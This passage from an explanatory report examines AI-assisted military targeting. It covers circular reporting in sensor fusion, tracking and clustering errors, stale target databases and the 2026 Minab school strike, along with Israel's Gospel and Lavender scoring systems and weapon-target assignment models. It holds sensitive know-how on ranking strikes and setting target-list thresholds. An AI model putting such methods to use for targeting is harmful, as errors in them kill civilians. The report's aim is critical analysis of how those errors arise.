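The improvement from 30 to 24 metres is justified only if the two sensors' errors are independent. Suppose the second report came instead from a soldier who watched the first sensor's video and typed in a rough position. His figure contains the sensor's error plus his own, so it adds no information about where the truck is. The best estimate is still 100 metres, with a standard deviation of 30.

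Software that assumes the reports are independent will still give an estimate of 118 metres with a standard deviation of 24 metres. The real standard deviation of that estimate is about 31 metres, slightly worse than that of the first report alone. The software's 95% range would contain the truck only about 86% of the time. The problem grows as the same report is repeated. If nine offices forward it and the software counts nine sensors, the stated standard deviation falls from 30 metres to 10 while the real one stays at 30.

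Double counting distorts estimates of identity even more than estimates of position. In the earlier example of 10,000 vehicles, an alert was right 31% of the time. If a second, independent sensor with the same error rates also flagged the vehicle, the probability that the alert was right would rise to 95%. A copy of the first alert would leave the probability at 31%, but the screen may still show two sources in agreement.

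Intelligence staff call this circular reporting, and Llinas and colleagues list two other names for it, "rumor-propagation" and "self-intoxication". It could easily happen in a system that reads both video and text. A model detects a tank, and an icon appears on the map. An officer mentions the tank in a chat, a program extracts "tank near the mill" from his message, and the database records a second sighting. Language models could also cause it. CSIS describes Palantir examples in which AI agents in MSS analyse detections from other systems. If someone saved an agent's summary as a new document, a later search could treat it as new evidence.

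Reports can also share an error without being copies. If jamming has shifted a drone's estimate of its own position by 30 metres, the object positions calculated from ten of its frames will all be wrong by about the same amount, and averaging them won't remove the error.

Covariance intersection is a cautious method for cases where nobody knows how far two sources depend on each other. It replaces the sum of the two sources' information with a weighted average:

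1/σ² = ω/σ₁² + (1 − ω)/σ₂²

Here σ₁ and σ₂ are the two standard deviations, σ is the combined one, and ω is a weight between 0 and 1. For the two reports on the road, equal weights give the same estimate of 118 metres, but with a standard deviation of 34 metres instead of 24. The uncertainty is smallest at ω = 1, which keeps only the better report, at 100 metres with a standard deviation of 30. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) gives a similar example with two equally good estimates, where the combined estimate is correctly no more certain than either one. In two dimensions, the method can still reduce uncertainty, for instance when one sensor measures distance well and the other measures direction well.

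According to *State Estimation* (2026), covariance intersection is too pessimistic because it treats all its sources as fully correlated. Combining nine independent sensors, each with a standard deviation of 30 metres, should reduce the standard deviation to 10 metres, but covariance intersection would leave it at 30. A commander who needs a position accurate enough for a strike might then have to wait for more data, even though the existing data is sufficient.

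The alternative is to record where each report came from. Llinas and colleagues call this record a pedigree, which travels with a message and contains whatever the receiving system needs to process the message correctly. Two drones can also send a ground station only the information each has added since their last shared estimate, so the station can combine their contributions without counting the old estimate twice. Both methods work only if every link in the chain preserves the record, but an officer who retypes a sighting into a chat usually leaves it out.

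### Starting and dropping tracks

A tracker shouldn't create a permanent object from every detection. Many trackers start a provisional track and confirm it only if more detections follow. Suppose the rule requires detections in at least two of the next four frames. If the model detects a real truck in 70% of frames, the rule confirms the track 92% of the time. If false alerts appear at the same spot in 10% of frames, the rule confirms only 5% of false tracks. These figures assume that frames are independent, but a rock that looks like a truck will look like one in every frame, so the rule will confirm it.

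When a truck drives under trees, the tracker keeps predicting its position for a while and then drops the track if the truck hasn't reappeared. If the truck reappears after that, the software starts a second track for it, which splits the truck's history and inflates the count.

A false merge is the opposite error, in which the tracker joins two objects into one track. The count is too low, and the track may combine one vehicle's label with another's position. Two trucks that pass each other can also swap identities. If an analyst identified one truck as military before they met, that label may now follow the other, civilian truck, and the map will show its track as an unbroken line.

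Developers can reduce false merges by narrowing the gate, but they will get more split tracks. The right balance depends on how the tracks will be used. A few swapped identities do little harm to a rough estimate of traffic on a supply route, but a single swap can direct a strike meant for one particular vehicle at another.

MOTA, a widely used score for trackers, hides this difference. It adds up missed objects, false detections and identity switches, divides by the number of true object appearances across all frames, and subtracts the result from 1. With 1,000 true appearances, 100 misses, 50 false detections and two identity switches, the score is 84.8%, compared with 85% without the switches. Other scores, such as IDF1, give more weight to keeping identities right. The accuracy figures published for Maven and Avengers cover detections, so they don't measure how often either system follows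 the wrong vehicle.

### From events to suspected sites

Some targets are places or activities that no single detection shows. A supply depot might appear only as a pattern of trucks that stop at the same spot. Analysts can find such patterns with density-based clustering, which groups events that lie close together and leaves out isolated ones.

The best-known method, DBSCAN, needs two settings, a radius and a minimum number of events. An event starts a cluster if at least that many events, including itself, lie within the radius. The cluster takes in all of those events, then does the same around each new member that also meets the minimum, until there are no more events to add. Suppose software has logged seven truck stops along a road, at 0, 40, 80, 300, 340, 380 and 700 metres, and the minimum is three events.

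| Radius | Result |
|---|---|
| 30 m | No cluster |
| 50 m | Two clusters of three stops, and one isolated stop |
| 250 m | One cluster of six stops, and one isolated stop |
| 350 m | One cluster of all seven stops |

The same data can therefore show no site, two small sites or one site 700 metres long, depending on the radius. In the last case, the "site" includes every building between the first stop and the last. The algorithm can't determine the right radius, so an analyst has to choose it from knowledge of the activity, such as how far apart drivers park when they unload at a depot.

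The time window also affects which events are clustered together. A two-hour window puts morning and evening deliveries in separate clusters, while a one-day window joins them. Doubling the radius quadruples the area, so doubling both the radius and the time window gives each event about eight times as many unrelated neighbours. Settings that work in open country can merge most of a city's events into one cluster.

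Even a well-drawn cluster shows only that events are concentrated. Bakeries, clinics and petrol stations also attract regular traffic, so an analyst needs other evidence to establish what a place is for. Llinas and colleagues note that clustering will find a convoy if the word just means a group of vehicles close together, but is not enough if a convoy must have a lead vehicle, because clustering would also pick out a traffic jam.

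They also describe how analysts can turn a pattern into a detector. The analyst finds unusual contacts, payments and movements around one terrorist cell, builds a general model from a few such cases, tests it on more data, and then lets software search live data for matches. The weak point is generalizing from so few cases, because a pattern that fits three known cells may also fit thousands of families or businesses. The base-rate problem from the previous section then applies to people.

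### Deciding which records match

Entity resolution means deciding whether two database records describe the same person, unit or place. It resembles matching detections to tracks, except that the evidence is names, numbers and documents. One report may mention "3rd Battery" and another "3 Bty, 12th Regt", or two translators may spell a village's name differently.

Software usually begins by putting names and dates into a standard form. It then scores pairs of records on how well they agree, giving more weight to rare details, so a shared serial number counts for more than a shared common surname. Many systems merge high-scoring pairs automatically and leave the doubtful ones for a person to review.

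Even a tiny error rate matters because there are so many pairs of records. A database with 10,000 records contains almost 50 million possible pairs, so if the software wrongly matched one pair in a million, it would make about 50 false merges. Most programs reduce the number of comparisons by comparing only records that already share something, such as a district, but they then miss matches between records with different districts. Errors can also spread, because if the software merges record A with B and B with C, then A and C become one entity even if they have nothing in common.

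Linking a phone to a vehicle is a harder version of the problem. A Palantir engineer quoted in the TIME essay said that correlating intercepted communications with satellite images was "not a relevant domain for a human to exist in", because no person could compare thousands of images with thousands of hours of recordings. The essay describes the software as doing this almost instantly but gives no error rate.

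Suppose software is trying to match a phone to a vehicle, and the phone's approximate location covers an area with 200 vehicles. If each unrelated vehicle has a 10% chance of being in the phone's area at any later check, the first later check leaves about 20 of them, the second about two, and the third probably none. But repeated checks can't separate vehicles that always travel together.

### The shared data model

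A system that joins tracks, units, places and documents needs a common description of what kinds of things exist and how they can relate, which software engineers call an ontology. It might specify that a truck can belong to a unit, that a unit can occupy a place, and that a document can mention any of them. A user who clicks on a truck can then follow links to its suspected unit, the unit's base and the reports that mention the truck.

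Cukor recalled that analysts spent 97% of their time gathering data, which explains the appeal. If gathering took only half their time, they would have almost 17 times as long for analysis. Cukor founded the program and was estimating from memory, so the calculation shows the scale of the possible gain rather than what MSS achieved.

Other systems work on the same principle. According to The Insider's *General AI*, Palantir's Gotham platform draws on satellites, radar, bank transactions and social media, and identifies links between events, objects and people. In Ukraine's DELTA, one module shows both sides' positions on a map, another distributes targets among neighbouring units, and a third records drone crews' launch sites, routes and tasks. US Army Secretary Dan Driscoll said in May 2026 that DELTA integrates "every drone, every sensor, every strike platform". This is praise from a foreign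 official, and even if DELTA does connect every sensor, it may not match their reports correctly.

Much military data remains outside such models. When CSET examined how AI could help with ammunition supply and air sortie planning, it found that the main obstacle was access to data rather than software development. Much of the data the tools needed existed only at individual units, often in PowerPoint slides or spreadsheets that each unit had designed for itself. Neither case involved identifying targets, but a map of enemy positions can have similar gaps. An area may look empty because nobody is there, or because a unit has recorded what it knows only in a slide.

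Putting everything on one map can also hide how uncertain the links are. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a track is a military truck, an 80% chance that such a truck belongs to a certain battery, and a 70% chance that the document placing the battery at a nearby farm is still correct. If these are independent, the chance that all three hold is about 50%. But the map may show a single icon with the battery's name beside the farm.

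An analyst can check the weakest link only if the database records which sensor or document each link came from, when it came, and who accepted it. An analyst who collected printouts from several terminals at least knew which terminal each had come from. If the software keeps only the merged record, nobody can later separate the records of two trucks that it wrongly combined, or find the other conclusions that relied on the mistake.

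## From tracked objects to target lists

A track can show that a truck stopped at a farm at 14:00, but not whether attacking the truck or the farm would be lawful. Under the law of armed conflict, an object is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Sensors measure location well and nature fairly well. Evidence about purpose and use usually comes from documents, intercepted messages or long observation, and someone has to link it to the object's database record.

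### The target record

In the US system, an analyst proposes an object as a candidate target and opens a record for it. Staff then vet the record by checking whether the intelligence behind it is accurate. They validate the target by checking whether a strike would be lawful, follow the commander's rules and still serve the plan. They also compare the candidate with a no-strike list of protected places, such as hospitals, schools and embassies. Units nominate targets from the approved list for a particular day, and planners rank the nominations by their importance to the campaign.

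For fixed sites, much of this work happens years before any war. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of potential targets and gives each one a "basic encyclopedia" entry, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*. The facts in such an entry can have very different ages. This invented record describes a warehouse:

| Field | Value | Last observed |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Map coordinates | March 2025 |
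| Structure | Concrete, two storeys | March 2025 |
| Surroundings | No homes within 300 metres | August 2019 |
| Function | Ammunition store | June 2014 |
| Owner | An artillery regiment | June 2014 |

Suppose an analyst corrected the building's height in January 2026. If the software shows only the date of the last edit, the record looks a month old in February, even though the two facts that would justify a strike are more than 11 years old. A safer design gives every field its own date and expiry period. A building's position stays correct for decades, but its function may change within a year, and the number of people inside changes by the hour.

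Errors in a target list accumulate even when sites change slowly. If 2% of the sites on a list changed their use each year and nobody updated the records, about 22% of the recorded functions would be wrong after 12 years, or 215 in a list of 1,000. At 0.5% a year, 58 would be wrong. The real rate surely varies from country to country, and a force can estimate it only by rechecking a sample of its records.

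A no-strike list has the same weakness. It protects a school only if somebody has added the school to it. If two analysts relied on the same old report, and one classified a building as military while the other left it off the no-strike list, checking the target list against the no-strike list will reveal no conflict.

### Fixed sites and fleeting targets

Deliberate targeting starts from these databases. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a list of sites in Iran that the US has compiled over decades and that Central Command maintains under the scrutiny of military lawyers. Human reviewers look at the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they commonly ask for a computer-vision comparison of old and new satellite images.

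Dynamic targeting starts from a live track, so the position is current, but staff may have only minutes or hours to identify the object. In August 2021 a US drone crew in Kabul followed a white car for about eight hours and mistook its driver, an aid worker, for a bomber. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children, and the United States called it a "tragic mistake", according to Lawfare. The track was current and continuous, but the observers misinterpreted what the driver was doing.

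A database target can fail in the opposite way, when the weapon hits the exact coordinates but the building's use has changed since an analyst last looked. More sensors and better tracking do little to prevent this because buildings are not tracked.

According to Albergotti, the military's AI is mostly designed to find unknown or moving targets, not to recheck fixed ones that analysts have already identified. But MSS also handles fixed targets. Senior officials said the Pentagon used it in the Iran campaign to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons for them (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

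### The school at Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. It was a Saturday, when the Iranian working week begins, and children were in class. Iranian authorities reported the first strikes in the area at about 10:45. Newswav describes satellite images that show at least six precise hits inside a neighbouring Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval compound and a seventh on the school. A UN fact-finding mission later concluded that two cruise missiles had hit the school.

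The building had once belonged to the naval base. The New York Times (2026) traced its conversion using satellite images, and later reports added details. The table compares the changes on the ground with what happened in US intelligence systems.

| Date | At the site | In US systems |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The building stands inside the base compound | The database lists the compound as military |
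| 2016 | A fence separates the building from the base | No known change |
| 2017–18 | Separate entrances, a play area, painted walls and a football pitch are visible | No known change |
| 2019 | The building is a school | An analyst notes the changes in a separate tool |
| February 2026 | Children are in class | The building is still labelled as a military target |

The school's exact opening date is unclear, but by the time of the war, workers had removed the watchtowers near the building, opened three public entrances and painted the walls blue and pink. The school also appeared in Iranian business listings, according to a Reuters report that Albergotti cites.

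People briefed on the preliminary investigation told The New York Times that the DIA's "target coding" labelled the building a military target when the agency passed it to Central Command. Officers there used the outdated data to create the strike coordinates. The missiles appear to have hit the place the planners chose, so the later stages of the chain accurately followed a wrong label.

The DIA's priorities may be part of the reason. The agency had historically paid less attention to Iran's navy than to Iran's missiles, China or North Korea. When the Trump administration made the navy a top target of the war, it suddenly needed records that few analysts had had reason to maintain. Intelligence officers are expected to check old DIA data against imagery from the geospatial agency NGA. In March, investigators did not yet know why nobody had caught the error, or whether the DIA had newer information.

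### A correction that never arrived

In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes at Minab and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, explains that the tool was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets. At least two intelligence databases have never been linked to that database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the record.

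The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020. In the mid-2010s, some US target data on Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used for Minab was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the fence, the painted walls and the football pitch had appeared, and someone comparing it with the label could have caught the error. "Outdated intelligence" can therefore refer to an old image or an old label, and at Minab the label seems to have been older than the image.

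In July, three sources told CNN that senior officers had also received warnings that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted" (Reed, 2026, *US Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings' on School Massacre*). The alerts were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Two of the sources said commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

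Formal vetting could have caught the error too, but The Decoder describes it as optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed targets before the operation, but it is unclear whether anyone started formal vetting.

US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). That pace explains the pressure on reviewers better than it explains the age of the records. If checking a fixed site against a current image took half an hour, a team of 50 analysts could check 1,000 sites in ten hours. (The half hour and the team size are invented, though The New York Times writes that the DIA and NGA have dozens, even hundreds, of analysts at the combatant commands.) Because buildings don't move,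 analysts could have done most of that work in the months before the war. In the final hours, they would need to recheck only the sites most likely to have changed.

The Pentagon had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by roughly 90%, and the team at Central Command had shrunk from ten people to one, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg investigation. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site before the strike on the school. The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre scrapped a records database while it was developing an AI assistant to speed up its work.

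### Old data or too much trust in AI

In March, officials blamed people and old data. They told The New York Times that investigators had considered whether AI models or other data-processing software were at fault, but that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. Sources told The Washington Post (2026) that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. Albergotti argued that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since a closer comparison of satellite images or a simple internet search could have revealed the school. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, also calls the strike a human error, probably made worse by the cuts to civilian-harm staff.

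One organisation can trust another's faulty record without a machine-learning model being involved. In 1999 the CIA wrongly identified the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and a US airstrike killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA had used old maps, and military planners assumed it had verified the site.

Bloomberg's investigation, published in September, cited people involved in an unreleased Pentagon review who also blamed outdated intelligence and the staff cuts, but added overreliance on AI as a cause. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that MSS recommended the school site as one of the targets for the first day, and that some Central Command personnel trusted its recommendations too much. The software had cut the time needed to prepare target lists from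 hours to minutes. Erfan writes that some personnel expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence on Minab, but it did not.

The two accounts are compatible. The false label came from people and an old database, and trust in MSS may have removed a chance to catch it. If MSS took the site from the DIA record, a reviewer who treated the MSS recommendation as a second opinion was counting the same evidence twice.

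The reports conflict on how far AI was involved. The New York Times wrote in March that Claude, the Anthropic language model used with MSS, did not directly create targets but helped identify points of interest. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. "Suggested" could mean the model found new sites, or only that it retrieved and ranked entries from an existing list. Retrieval and ranking is much more likely for a site that had been in the database for more than a decade.

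The reports about warnings are also hard to reconcile. If the target-development platform showed alerts about old data, reviewers did not need MSS to raise one. Perhaps the platform and MSS were separate systems that did not share alerts, or perhaps commanders saw the alerts and more junior staff did not. Better software would fix a missing alert, but if people ignored the alert, the fix is a rule that blocks the strike until someone has rechecked the record.

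The September account draws on a more complete investigation than the March one, so it deserves more weight, but both depend on anonymous officials. Erfan's headline says the Pentagon "blames AI", which goes further than the findings in the article. Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

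Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on reducing civilian harm, offers a way to connect the two explanations. He told O'Connor (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026) that, in his experience, civilian casualties often came from unchallenged false assumptions. He said AI that copies current military tasks can speed up this type of error. He also said militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

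### What Central Command changed

After the strike, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to MSS. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which also draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says the software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is in military or civilian use. Central Command has added more open-source information on civilian activity and tightened the procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

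An automated check like this could be useful even if it made many mistakes. Suppose 10 of the 1,000 sites on a list have become civilian, and the check catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. Analysts would receive about 58 flags, eight of them correct, and could examine each one closely. But the check would miss two civilian sites. If reviewers treated a missing flag as proof that a site was military, those two would be in more danger than before. Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir has released error rates for the new checks.

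A more basic limit is that MSS cannot correct the authoritative intelligence databases. If it detects that a building has become a school, a person still has to get the finding into the official record. Otherwise the correction will stay in a separate system, as the analyst's note did in 2019, and another command that draws on the same database could still receive the old label.

### The dead, and the unpublished report

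Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives the local prosecutor's count of 156, including 120 schoolchildren, and the UN mission's count of 157, including 123 children. KTNV, a Las Vegas television station, reported 165 in March. Iranian officials told reporters that at least 175 people had died. CNN's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* cites Iranian state media's count of 168 children and 14 teachers, a total of 182. A UN communication in July cited at least 168 deaths in total, so some reports may have mistaken the total for the number of children killed.

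The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. EconoTimes quotes the offence as making a civilian object the object of an attack, while Shalev quotes a finding of an indiscriminate attack. These are legally separate offences, and the difference matters for interpreting how the mission understood the targeting error.

The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, testified in May that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. An officer from outside the command submitted an investigation report in April, according to members of Congress, but Cohen reports that Central Command held on to it and restricted access to the interviews. A US official told CNN that the report needed further examination because the failures went back years and involved several layers. In July, Democratic senators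 demanded the findings within a week (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, Pentagon officials reportedly planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections (Common Dreams, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*, 2026).

The elections took place on 3 November. On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released its findings. The public therefore doesn't know who bypassed the warnings, whether anyone vetted the site, or what MSS displayed to the people who approved it.

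### Gospel and the scoring of buildings

The record for Minab was old because people updated it too slowly. Israel's military has used software to create target records much faster. Yuval Abraham described one such system, Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), in *'A mass assassination factory'* (2023), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call. Gospel recommends as targets buildings and other structures that the military believes militants use. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said the military once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza, while the new system produced 100 a day.

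The Israeli military has described Gospel as a tool that extracts updated intelligence automatically and produces a recommendation for an analyst. The stated aim is for the recommendation to match the analyst's own identification completely. This measures agreement, which can rise because the software has improved or because analysts accept its output more readily. To measure accuracy, the military would need independent evidence about what was in the buildings. It has not published Gospel's inputs in detail, its threshold or its error rate.

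A broader definition of a target can also lengthen the list. According to Abraham's sources, the targets in the war that began in October 2023 included the homes of junior Hamas members, which the military had not marked in earlier operations. Commanders had to choose this broader definition, which the software could then apply faster than any team of analysts could.

### Lavender and the scoring of people

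Abraham's *'Lavender'* (2024), also for +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had been involved in using AI to generate targets. They said the Lavender system used mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to give almost everyone a rating from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak, the system marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

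Developers trained the system on data about known militants. It learned which characteristics they shared and looked for these in the rest of the population. Abraham cites a book by the head of the Israeli signals-intelligence unit, which gives examples of such inputs, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, often changing phones and often changing address. In a war, many civilians also change phones and move house, so the distribution of inputs may shift, as it does for a vision model when it snows.

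The training labels were also doubtful. One source said that developers used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil-defence workers in the training data. A model trained on those labels will give high ratings to other civil-defence workers. If testers use the same loose definition, they will count those ratings as correct.

About two weeks into the war, the officers said, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred names selected by Lavender. They judged about 90% to be correct, and the military then approved wide use of the lists. If the same error rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 would be wrong. With a sample of 300, sampling error alone would be roughly three percentage points either way. The errors reportedly included police officers and relatives of militants, as well as people misidentified through failures of entity resolution because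 they had the same name as a militant or used a phone that a militant had once owned.

### What happens when the threshold moves

Ratings become a target list only when someone sets a threshold. Here, 2,000 people in a hypothetical population of 100,000 belong to an armed group.

| Threshold | Members listed | Non-members listed | Length of list | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 600 | 29 | 629 | 5% |
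| 80 | 1,200 | 137 | 1,337 | 10% |
| 70 | 1,600 | 784 | 2,384 | 33% |
| 60 | 1,840 | 2,940 | 4,780 | 62% |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 adds 1,047 names, of which 647 (62%) are wrong. That share is much higher than the 33% for the list as a whole because the added names have the lowest scores on it. The low base rate has the same effect here as it did with rare vehicles.

A sample checked at a threshold of 80 would therefore be weak evidence of the accuracy of a list produced at 70. According to Abraham's sources, Lavender's threshold did change. One officer said they were under constant pressure to supply more targets, and attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough high-rated ones. Another said that when the military defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the system began to bring up police and civil-defence workers. The figure of 10% may be right for the list that staff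 sampled but too low for later lists.

Officers also said that they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. At that speed, one person could get through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. The check could catch a woman whom the software had listed by mistake, but not a male police officer, cousin or namesake. (Experiments on human reviewers suggest how well people catch such errors when they have more time and better evidence.)

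The Israeli military denies using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person is one. It described the tool as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people eligible for attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently under international law and the military's own rules.

Some of the evidence for a scoring system comes from the military itself. In a 2023 lecture that Abraham obtained, an officer who led AI work in the signals-intelligence unit described software that found people similar to known militants. He said his team ranked the results and set a threshold. He also said the military had used the software in 2021 to identify commanders of Hamas missile squads, and stressed that people made the final decisions. His account is hard to reconcile with the claim that the tools are merely databases, but it supports the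 military's point about human decisions. The 10% error rate, the 20-second reviews and the shifting thresholds rest on the anonymous officers' testimony.

The military could test those claims with its own data, but it may have stopped collecting some of the information it would need. In earlier wars, after a strike on a person's home, intelligence staff checked who had died, for instance by listening to relatives' phone calls. The officers said the military dropped this procedure for low-ranking suspects whom Lavender had marked, to save time. For those strikes, the officers often did not know whether the target was among the dead.

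## How software proposes a strike

Once they have a target list, planners must still choose which aircraft or launcher should strike each target, with which munition and when. On a traditional staff, according to Defense One (2026), a "weaponeer" matches targets with the available munitions and a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of each strike. Software now does much of the matching and presents the result as an action proposal.

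### What the operator sees

Once a user has selected a target, MSS compares nearby assets by time to strike, distance and fuel. CSIS writes that a recommendation algorithm proposes and ranks the candidates. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* calls this tool the AI Asset Tasking Recommender and lists other factors in the ranking, including the most suitable munition, what each aircraft is carrying and where friendly forces are. MSS can also pass on the strike order. Sandboxx reports that Maven sent fire orders to a rocket launcher in a 2020 test and by 2023 could generate missions through the Army's artillery software.

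A ranking needs a rule for combining these factors. In this invented example, three assets could strike a parked truck:

| Asset | Time to strike | Distance | How long it can wait nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocket launcher | 4 minutes | 60 km | Does not apply |
| Fighter aircraft | 8 minutes | 120 km | 15 minutes |
| Armed drone | 10 minutes | 30 km | 5 hours |

The launcher is the fastest, but the drone is the closest and can wait the longest. If the truck might drive off, the drone's endurance may matter more than a six-minute delay, because the drone can follow it. Somebody has to decide how many minutes of delay an extra hour of fuel is worth. Neither Palantir nor the Pentagon has published the weights MSS gives to these factors.

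The table also has no column for people who live beside the road. CSIS writes that MSS brings information about civilian populations into the same interface, but CSIS does not say whether the ranking algorithm uses this information. Sandboxx's list of factors, which may be incomplete, includes friendly forces but not civilians.

Ukraine's Kropyva, which dates from 2014, follows a much simpler rule. A commander enters a target's coordinates into a tablet, and the program calculates the direction and distance of fire and assigns the target to the nearest artillery battery or missile launcher. The TIME essay compares this to Uber. Anyone with a map can check such a rule, but a program that always picks the nearest battery can leave others idle. If one battery can reach two targets and a second battery farther back can reach only one of them, the program will assign both targets to the first.

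### The assignment problem

Avoiding this kind of waste means planning for all the targets together, a task that operations researchers call weapon-target assignment. The standard model, which *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems* (2026) sets out, looks for the plan that leaves the least target value standing:

minimise Σᵢ Vᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

Here Vᵢ is the value of target i, a number that expresses its priority. The probability that weapon j destroys target i is pᵢⱼ, and xᵢⱼ is 1 if the plan sends weapon j to target i and 0 if it doesn't. The product Πⱼ runs over all the weapons and gives the probability that target i survives. (A weapon sent elsewhere contributes a factor of 1.) The sum Σᵢ adds up the expected surviving value of all the targets. The model assumes that weapons succeed or fail independently, and a separate constraint requires the plan to send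 each weapon to exactly one target.

Suppose target 1 has a value of 10 and target 2 a value of 6. Weapon A destroys target 1 with a probability of 0.8 and target 2 with a probability of 0.7. For weapon B the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.1. There are four possible plans:

| Plan | Left of target 1 | Left of target 2 | Total left | Total if using A on target 2 adds a harm cost of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
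| A and B on target 1 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| A on target 1, B on target 2 | 2.0 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| B on target 1, A on target 2 | 3.0 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 7.8 |
| A and B on target 2 | 10.0 | 1.6 | 11.6 | 14.6 |

Taking the best single match first gives a poor result here, as it did when matching detections to trucks. It assigns A to target 1, which removes 8 of value. B can then remove another 1.4 from target 1 or 0.6 from target 2, so it also goes to target 1, and 6.6 of value remains. The best plan sends A to target 2 and B to target 1, leaving only 4.8, because B is nearly as good as A against target 1 but almost useless against target 2.

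A computer can easily compare four plans, but ten weapons and ten targets allow 10 billion plans, and 200 of each allow about 10⁴⁶⁰. *Weapon-Target Assignment Problem with Interference Constraints using Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2019) cites a 1986 proof that the problem is NP-complete, which means no known method solves every large case quickly. According to *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, solving a case with 200 weapons and 200 targets takes at least several tens of minutes in practice. Developers therefore often settle for shortcuts, such as the best-match-first method.

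CSIS says the MSS algorithm ranks assets "for a given strike", which suggests that it handles one target at a time. If several users each accept the top-ranked asset for their own target, their combined choices could resemble the plan that leaves 6.6, even if each ranking is correct for its target.

A force can also do better than 4.8 by firing one weapon and waiting for the result. Suppose it sends B to target 1 first. If B succeeds, A goes to target 2, and 1.8 of value remains on average. If B fails, A goes to target 1, and 8 remains. The average remaining value is 0.7 × 1.8 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.66. This works only if somebody can tell, before A has to leave, whether B destroyed the target.

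### Harms and costs outside the formula

The last column of the table adds civilian harm. Suppose families live near target 2, A is a large bomb, and a planner puts the expected harm at 3 on the same scale as the target values. The plan that was best now scores 7.8, and sending both weapons to target 1 becomes the better choice at 6.6. In the first calculation, the number of families near target 2 could not affect the ranking because the formula had no term for civilian harm.

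Somebody still has to choose the size of the penalty for harm. If it were below 1.8, the original plan, which harms the families, would still rank first. A high enough target value can also outweigh the penalty. If a commander doubled the value of target 2 to 12, the original plan would again rank first, at 9.6 against 12.6 for the next best.

The software could instead apply a fixed limit, removing every pairing of weapon and target likely to harm more than a set number of civilians, however valuable the target. Within that limit, it would treat a strike likely to kill one civilian the same as a strike likely to kill none, unless the formula also included a penalty for civilian harm.

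The same applies to ammunition. *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2026) adds the cost of the weapons fired as a second objective. In the toy case, using B as a second shot at target 1 removes only 1.4 of value, so the force should hold B back if firing it costs 2. The standard model can't propose holding B back because it requires every weapon to be assigned to a target. This is a practical concern for MSS. Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said in September 2026 that the war with Iran had shown the need to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions inventory, Defense One reported.

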